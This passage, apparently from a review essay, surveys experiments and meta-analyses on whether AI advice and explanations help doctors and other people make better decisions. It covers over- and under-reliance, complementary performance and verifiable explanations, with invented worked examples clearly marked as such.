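the pair beats the person if *p* × RAIR > *q* × (1 − RSR)

the pair beats the AI if *q* × RSR > *p* × (1 − RAIR)

The physicians kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when its advice was correct. Even if they had kept all 48 right answers, they would still have been less accurate than CORA.

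Both conditions can hold only if RAIR and RSR add up to more than 100%. Someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong ends up between their own accuracy and the AI's.

### When the person and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in experiments cited in favour of explanations, the AI alone was often more accurate than people with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. In the food experiment, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and the AI alone 75%.

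Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and about 100 people completed each condition. Two of the tasks were to judge whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, one with beer reviews and the other with book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third task was 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI got 65% of them right.

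One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of these explanations:

- the words or arguments that supported the AI's answer
- the words or arguments for the AI's answer and for the runner-up
- an adaptive version, which included the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low

LIME chose the highlighted words in the reviews. In some conditions, one of the researchers chose them instead, to see whether better explanations would help more. A researcher wrote or adapted all the arguments for the logic questions.

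People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people in every condition. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlights supporting the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%), and neither did any other explanation in any task.

The overall result combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot and learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after each answer whether they were right, which rarely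 happens in a clinic. The results split by whether the AI was right or wrong also depend on only eight AI mistakes in each set of reviews and seven in the logic questions.

The experiment shows that explanations added little when people also saw the AI's confidence score. It doesn't show whether explanations would have helped people who saw only the AI's answer. A confidence score is hard to improve on because it directly estimates how likely the AI is to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each increase of 0.1 in that ability, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), improved the pair's accuracy relative to the better of the person and the AI by about two percentage points.

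### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools results from many experiments. To combine results from different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In the beer task, the standard deviation was five or six percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 would be a difference of about half a percentage point.

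Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine usable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People who had an AI with explanations did much better than people working without AI, but on average no better than people who had an AI without explanations. The second comparison used only 999 observations and excluded Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The meta-analysis counted confidence scores as explanations, so that experiment had no condition in which people used an AI without explanations.

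Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, with 370 effect sizes. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without.

Two newer syntheses update these results. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) tripled the number of articles to 27 and counted confidence scores as part of the baseline without explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, containing 1,955 effect sizes.

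| Meta-analysis | Person with AI vs person alone | Explained AI vs unexplained AI | Person with AI vs better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (explained AI only) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (explained AI only) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

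Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Haag's effect of 0.09 is statistically significant but is probably higher than the true benefit, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and only 0.05 (not significant) in those with a low risk. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly from one another.

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues appears more favourable to explanations, because people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave one. But those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's comparison is better evidence of what explanations add, because each experiment included a group that used an AI without explanations. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

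### Why a stronger AI makes the test harder

In the 2024 meta-analysis, person-AI pairs outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

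Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the split could also arise because people mostly keep their own answers. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people switched to correct advice that contradicted their answer 34% of the time, and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 80% of the time. People who behave this way will be slightly more accurate than they would be alone, which is enough to beat a weaker AI but not a much stronger one.

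In those datasets, exactly one of the person and the AI was right in 34% of cases. If that share and people's habits stayed the same, the two conditions above mean that the pair would beat either one alone only if the AI was between about nine percentage points less accurate than the person and three points more accurate. The AIs were actually eight points more accurate.

A very accurate AI also leaves few mistakes for a person to correct. If it is right on 97 of 100 scans, a radiologist who catches all three of its mistakes but wrongly overrides four correct labels will still do worse than the AI.

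### An uninformative explanation or an unused one?

If an explanation doesn't improve decisions, it may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) distinguish these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal reasoner would do with the same information. This reasoner knows how often each piece of information occurs with each correct answer, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

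Suppose the bleed detector flags 100 scans, 80 with a bleed and 20 with only harmless calcium. A heatmap's hottest spot sometimes falls where calcium often builds up. The table gives invented numbers for two heatmap methods.

| | Bleeds with the hot spot there | Calcium with the hot spot there | Right answers by an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | – | – | 80 |
| Flag and heatmap A | 10 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85 |
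| Flag and heatmap B | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 80 |

With only the flag, the best policy is to accept it every time. With heatmap A, the ideal reasoner rejects the 25 flags with a hot spot in that area. This corrects 15 false alarms but misses 10 bleeds. With heatmap B, those 25 scans are as likely to show a bleed as the others, so the hot spot doesn't help.

Now suppose real doctors accept every flag with or without a heatmap and get 80 right. If they saw heatmap B, nobody could have done better with that information. If they saw heatmap A, they could have gotten five more right, and training or a clearer display might help. But if they already rejected the same 25 flags without a heatmap, they would get 85 right, and heatmap A would add no useful information.

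The value of an explanation also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed bleed were twice as bad as a false alarm, rejecting those 25 flags would do more harm than good, so the ideal reasoner would ignore heatmap A.

Guo and colleagues prove that no heatmap can help an ideal reasoner who uses everything in the scan, because the software computes the heatmap from the scan and its own output. This kind of explanation can only help people who don't fully use the original information, which includes all real doctors. Researchers should therefore check what their participants are missing before choosing an explanation.

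The benchmark helps explain Bansal and colleagues' results on reviews. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost nothing to what participants' decisions already reflected without them, apart from one type of highlight on book reviews, so even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from most of them. In the fake hotel review task, by contrast, people's decisions had captured only about a fifth of the available benefit, and highlights raised their accuracy by ten percentage points.

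But random highlights also raised accuracy by seven points, perhaps because people followed an accurate AI more often. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people used the information in the explanation. The benchmark is also only an estimate. For images and long texts, researchers have to group similar cases, which can hide details a person would notice.

The same approach can guide the design of explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to show which inputs affect how much the AI's prediction could add to people's own judgements. In an online experiment, people's improvement over working alone was larger when they saw both this explanation and ordinary SHAP than when they saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. This is evidence of augmentation, but complementary performance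 would also require people with the AI to outperform the AI alone.

### How radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own evidence

People can also misuse the AI's prediction itself. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible condition without seeing the histories, so the histories could have helped the radiologists outperform it.

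Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their probability estimates towards the AI's. This made their assessments better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Extra information would never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence incorrectly.

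Using a statistical model, Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own evidence. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1, and the AI also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%, and a radiologist who multiplies the two odds is counting the shadow twice.

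The study did not test explanations. A heatmap might show the radiologist that the AI is relying on a shadow they have already considered, or it might look like independent confirmation and make the double counting worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these errors, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

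### Is beating both the right standard?

Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a person with an AI only if the combination adds something. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that if the pair doesn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, people could just use whichever is better. But they accept augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person alone, as a reasonable goal when legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation.

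In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of AI in general should focus more on what people achieve with it. They worry that testing AI systems without people steers developers towards replacing people. They would also measure what people learn, how much mental effort they need and whether they feel in control, which comparisons of error rates don't capture.

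In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (January 2026), Ferrario, Facchini and Durán questioned complementary performance as a stand-alone standard. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about today's patient. A person and an AI that both perform poorly can pass by doing slightly better together. An overall pass can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, however much extra time it takes. If an AI never makes a mistake, no pair that includes it can pass, even though a doctor who always defers to it would be perfectly reliable.

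Ferrario and colleagues propose asking when a patient or regulator has good reason to accept the pair's answer. Their approach, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in accepting an answer if a reliable process produced it. Past complementary performance is strong evidence of reliability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Other evidence includes whether the process meets the standards of the field, whether it works on new kinds of cases, and whether the hospital trains its staff and monitors mistakes.

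These objections are convincing reasons not to use complementary performance as the only test, but the comparison with the AI alone is still just as informative. A hospital that knows only that its doctors improved with a tool might not realise that they override the tool's correct answers more often than they catch its mistakes. Most studies don't allow this comparison. In the 2026 meta-analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone.

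"Team" can also mean very different things. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined 86 papers on human-AI teams and related collaborations. Some studied one person taking advice from an AI, while others studied several people working with an AI. Of the 27 papers about one person and an AI, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. Shi and colleagues chose the papers to expose such differences, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. But a result about one endoscopist with an AI is weak evidence about an intensive-care team, and an average that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

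Explanations may still be worthwhile when a person working with the AI can't outperform the AI alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, an explanation that brings the doctor's accuracy closer to the AI's is useful, provided it doesn't make the most dangerous mistakes harder to catch. An explanation might also help a trainee learn to read scans, which researchers could test by having the trainee read new scans without the AI.

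## When do explanations help people notice that the AI is wrong?

In experiments so far, explanations have often either made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right, or changed very little. Researchers have proposed three possible reasons, and each leads to different predictions about when an explanation will work.

People may agree with an AI more often simply because it gives an explanation, which they take as a sign of a competent system without weighing its content. A persuasive explanation can therefore lead people to trust incorrect advice, a problem that Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call the "white box paradox" in *Explanations considered harmful*. If this account is right, an unreadable explanation should raise agreement almost as much as a good one, both when the advice is correct and when it is incorrect.

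People may also skip explanations because checking them takes more effort than it saves, as the food experiment suggested. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between working on the problem and accepting the AI's answer. If an argument about an exam question takes as much effort to read as the question, many people will accept the answer. Explanations should then reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow and people are paid well for a right answer.

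*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because even an unfaithful explanation can contain evidence that settles the question. They expect most feature attributions to fail because they show what influenced the AI, not whether its answer is right.

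### Routes through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

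On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, seeing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route followed incorrect advice less often. They were also more accurate overall, which suggests they hadn't just become more suspicious of the AI. The result for mazes of 25 by 25 was inconclusive. A route through a small maze is as easy to check as one through a large maze, so an explanation has to save people work as well as be checkable.

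In the second experiment, a new group read the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). They over-relied more than people who saw the route drawn, and about as much as people who saw only the recommendation. This is evidence against the persuasion account, which predicts that a long list of directions would increase over-reliance simply because it is an explanation. But the comparison with the recommendation alone was exploratory, and the data may have been too noisy to show a small increase.

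People also followed incorrect advice less often when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the recommendation, or accept fewer credits to also get the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

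In one experiment, 15 people saw a route that turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them followed the AI when it was wrong. But marking the route this way requires already knowing where the mistake is, and a system that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct them without a person's help. The experiment shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, but real explanations rarely make mistakes so obvious.

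### Answers that people can check

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help people check some answers but not others. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise in the first few lines, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to criticise the film. Fok and Weld call this kind of mistake "plausible but wrong", and think it explains why highlights so rarely expose an error.

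One review sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with explanations outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone. Those five covered mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Among the 24 where it didn't, people with explanations outperformed both in only three, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

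This pattern is impressive, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they class the food experiment as one in which people couldn't check the answer, although its ingredient lists sometimes named food that wasn't on the plate.

Sometimes an explanation lets people check a positive answer but not a negative one. A person can reject a proposed route that crosses a wall, but that doesn't prove the maze has no exit. Similarly, a doctor can inspect the spot marked by the bleed detector's overlay and confirm or dismiss a bleed there, but when the software finds no bleed, there is no marked spot to inspect. An overlay may therefore help doctors catch false alarms more than missed bleeds.

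Other mistakes are impossible to notice at the time. Suppose two people with identical records apply for loans, the AI predicts that both will repay, and one defaults. By the usual definition, accepting the AI's advice was appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applicants. Fok and Weld would prefer to ask whether the decision-maker relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) used predictions about income and reoffending. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

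For decisions like these, knowing where the AI tends to fail may be more useful. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure misjudges snow, so they override the camera in snowy landscapes and trust it elsewhere. Showing users how accurate the AI has been on similar past cases could give them similar knowledge without requiring them to interpret an explanation.

### When the explanation exposes a flaw

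An explanation might also help by revealing that the AI reached its answer in an absurd way. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer detector that highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would notice such flaws. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

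Clinicians saw two of the nine cases without AI, as a baseline. For the others, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and some from systematically biased models.

Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when participants saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain is the combined effect of predictions and explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations helped when the model was sound.

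According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density doesn't indicate pneumonia, discard the prediction and then diagnose the patient unaided. The verification account fits this result well, because a faulty reason for diagnosing pneumonia doesn't show whether the patient has it. But the clinicians may also have barely looked at the images, as the effort account would suggest. Eye-tracking could help distinguish between the two accounts.

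### Right advice with a wrong explanation

A bad explanation can also accompany a good answer. Someone who notices the flaw may reject correct advice, and even if they don't, they have to solve the problem themselves. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023) studied this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. They call an explanation incorrect if it doesn't fit the AI's answer, so the advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong.

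The table shows the four combinations for an invented photograph of a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest and a black face. The AI's wrong answer is a summer tanager, which is red all over and has no such crest.

| AI's answer | Explanation | What the reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal (right) | "Red, with a crest and a black face" (fits) | Check the photograph and accept the answer |
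| Cardinal (right) | "Red all over, with no crest" (doesn't fit) | See the crest and reject a correct answer |
| Tanager (wrong) | "Red all over, with no crest" (fits) | See the crest and reject the answer |
| Tanager (wrong) | "Red, with a crest and a black face" (doesn't fit) | Find that the description matches the photograph and accept a wrong answer, unless they know what a tanager looks like |

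A study that varies only whether the advice is right would mix these situations together. In the third row, the explanation exposes the mistake because it fits the AI's answer. In the last row, a novice who carefully checks the description against the photograph could become more confident in the wrong answer.

To calculate RAIR and RSR, Morrison and colleagues had participants identify each bird alone before showing them the AI's answer with an explanation. The explanations were descriptions for one group and photographs of example birds for another. Every participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the results, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts.

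That result must come from the content of the explanations rather than their mere presence, because people saw an explanation either way. People who knew less about birds were less able to protect themselves from a misleading explanation. The harm may also continue after people stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues describe a similar experiment on architectural styles, in which incorrect written explanations made people less accurate both with the AI and when they later did the task alone.

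### Choosing better examples

Better content can also help people find mistakes. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script they were unlikely to know. Each digit came with an AI's classification and three training images from the class the AI had chosen. Half of the 36 classifications were wrong.

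One group saw the training images that the AI's network treated as most similar to the new digit. This is a common way to choose examples, but it can hide mistakes. If the AI has put an untidy digit in the wrong class, the most similar images in that class may be untidy in the same way, so the classification will look reasonable.

The other group saw more typical members of the class. Ford and Keane's method uses LIME to find the patches of an image that matter for recognising each digit, and a second technique to discard patches that matter little across the class. It then builds a prototype from the median value of each pixel in the class and picks the three images closest to the prototype in the important patches. If the AI is wrong, the new digit should look out of place beside these images.

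| | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| How correct people thought wrong classifications were (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct people thought right classifications were (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more critical of the AI's mistakes but not of its correct answers, and people also worked faster. If the examples had made people suspicious of the AI in general, they would have rated its correct answers lower too. The result fits the verification account, since people who couldn't read the script could still compare shapes.

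But participants rated the AI's answers and did not have to identify a digit or act on an answer. Ford and Keane calculated from the ratings that people judged the AI correctly 70% of the time with typical examples and 65% with similar ones. There was no group without examples, so typical examples may be no better than none. The high error rate may also have made people more careful than usual. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the benefit.

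### Making people think first

Designers can leave the explanation as it is and try to make people engage with it. In an online study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. All its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so people could spot a mistake by comparing the list with the picture.

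In two designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In three others, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from research on how to keep doctors from diagnosing too quickly.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Explanation after an answer, a wait or a click |
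|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI correct (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The estimates in the second row follow from the overall figures and the AI's accuracy. They suggest that the forcing designs helped people resist incorrect advice but also led them to follow correct advice less often, which would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. The veterinary radiologists who gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's assessments showed a similar but much smaller trade-off.

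When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still found the right ingredient far less often than people without AI. The mistakes were easy to check, but few people caught them until something slowed them down. This supports the effort account and shows that an explanation people can verify is of little use if they don't try to verify it. Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanation contributed to the drop from 49% to 8% or the suggestion alone caused it. The figures also combine the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first.

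People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. Both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy effort also improved significantly at choosing the best substitute. They were also the ones who preferred the simpler designs, so if a hospital lets staff turn off such a feature, the people who benefit most might do so.

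### Less directive advice

Advice that leaves more of the decision open might also make people think. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physicians had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose six difficult cases, and five specialists rated every possible treatment for each. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

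Each physician saw one form of advice on most cases and no AI on one.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made the best decisions when the AI gave one recommendation, the most directive form of advice. They did significantly better with it than with options to avoid, but no form of advice differed significantly from having none. The AI's recommendations were mostly poor in these cases, so the physicians must have improved on them somehow.

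They did not do this by recognising and ignoring poor recommendations. They chose the AI's exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the recommendation was poor, the share of choices that were neighbouring plans, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none, also rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this increase was not significant. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. With poor advice, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

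RAIR and RSR leave out some patterns, including the one in which a physician starts with a poor plan, gets poor advice and ends with a good plan. This pattern never occurred among the dermatology physicians who used CORA, but they chose between fixed answers, while a treatment plan can be partly right. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation led physicians to reassess the patient. A few comments support this. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

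The less directive formats offered little protection from bad advice. When the AI listed poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without AI. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose a treatment it had flagged fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and with only six cases, one unusual patient could change the results.

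Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case across the study. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, but 23 of the physicians who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Several who saw options to consider were frustrated by conflicting suggestions, and Sivaraman and colleagues think making sense of these took attention away from the patient.

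## Does the same explanation work for experts and novices?

All 228 physicians in the sepsis experiment worked in critical care, so it can't show how less specialised doctors would have used the same advice. Novices might gain more from an explanation than experts because they respond to it differently, for example by accepting advice more readily once they see a marked region. Or both groups could respond the same way, with novices gaining more only because they make more mistakes for the AI to correct.

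A hospital deciding who should get a tool mainly needs to know how much experts and novices each gain from it. A designer deciding whether to build separate explanations for the two groups also needs to know why they gain, because separate versions are hard to justify if both groups respond the same way.

### Annotated scans and X-rays

Gaube and colleagues' experiment on head scans used three of the four arms in the invented hospital study, leaving out the one with meaningless explanations. The explanations were annotations on the scans. In 2023, radiologists and novices from ten countries read the scans in three sessions, one for each arm, in random order. The novices were medical trainees and doctors from other specialties.

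Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed, but they did not save time. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. An annotation gives an uncertain doctor a specific spot to check, which may explain why annotations helped most when there was a bleed to mark.

Participants, especially the novices, found annotated advice more useful than the prediction alone. But the food experiment showed that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less, so this doesn't show that novices' diagnoses improved more. The average participant was 28.5 years old, so few of the radiologists can have had decades of practice, and senior consultants might have responded differently.

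Some of the same researchers had already run two experiments with chest X-rays. In the first, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight X-rays. Each X-ray came with written diagnostic advice but no annotations. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Each participant received incorrect advice on two randomly chosen cases.

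| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the advice was incorrect | 40 points | 38 points |
| Got both cases with incorrect advice right | 28% | 17% |
| Got both cases with incorrect advice wrong | 28% | 42% |

The last two rows imply that radiologists diagnosed about half of the cases correctly when the advice was incorrect, compared with 38% for the other doctors. Radiologists may resist incorrect advice better, or they may just be better at reading X-rays. Nobody made a diagnosis without advice, so we don't know how many correct diagnoses the incorrect advice changed, which is what RSR measures.

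Radiologists were better at sensing when advice was wrong. They rated incorrect advice about one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. But incorrect advice reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but experience did not significantly predict which radiologists got every case with incorrect advice wrong.

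In the second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed the same X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors. On half of the X-rays, they added an explanation in the form of arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist had drawn the arrows, and all the advice was correct.

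Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the other doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant. This is evidence that arrows helped the other doctors, but only weak evidence that they helped radiologists less. The two gains differ by 2.3 points, and the published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference of roughly −5 to +9 points, so the data are compatible with equal gains or a larger gain for radiologists.

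Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as right if the doctor agreed with the advice. Since the advice was always correct, higher accuracy just meant more agreement. The arrows may have made doctors more willing to agree with the advice without making them better at judging it. The researchers left out incorrect advice because, with so few cases, a mistake might have led participants to dismiss the adviser altogether. They suspect that the doctors would have followed incorrect advice too.

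About half the participants thought the advice came from an experienced radiologist. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.3 for those participants, but by only about 1.3 for participants who thought the advice came from an AI. This difference was not significant either, but it makes the effect of arrows when people think the advice comes from an AI less certain than the overall result suggests.

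In 2024, Prinster and colleagues tested incorrect AI advice with two types of explanation: local ones, which concern the case at hand, and global ones, which concern how the system reaches its decisions in general. According to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, both radiologists and other doctors tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that incorrect advice made doctors perform significantly worse with either type. Expertise evidently did not stop radiologists from trusting the AI more quickly when given a local explanation, but the two groups may still have differed in how many mistakes they made.

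### Which is worse, rejecting correct advice or following incorrect advice?

In the head-scan experiment, under-reliance harmed diagnoses more than over-reliance did. Cabitza and colleagues found the same in their six diagnostic settings, where under-reliance was also more common. In most of those settings the AI was right about 80% of the time, so doctors had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow incorrect advice.

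How much this matters depends on the doctor's accuracy. The table shows an invented novice who is right on 60% of scans without AI and an invented expert who is right on 90%. Both behave like the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. They switch to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicts them, and 20% of the time when they are right and it is wrong. The AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

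| Reader and AI accuracy | Wrong answers kept despite correct advice, per 1,000 scans | Right answers given up for incorrect advice, per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, AI right 80% of the time | 211 | 24 |
| Expert, AI right 80% of the time | 53 | 36 |
| Novice, AI right 60% of the time | 158 | 48 |
| Expert, AI right 60% of the time | 40 | 72 |

For the novice, under-reliance is the larger problem if the AI is right more than about 31% of the time. For the expert, the threshold is about 73%. Even with an AI that is right 80% of the time, over-reliance could be the larger problem for the expert if the expert and the AI often had trouble with the same scans.

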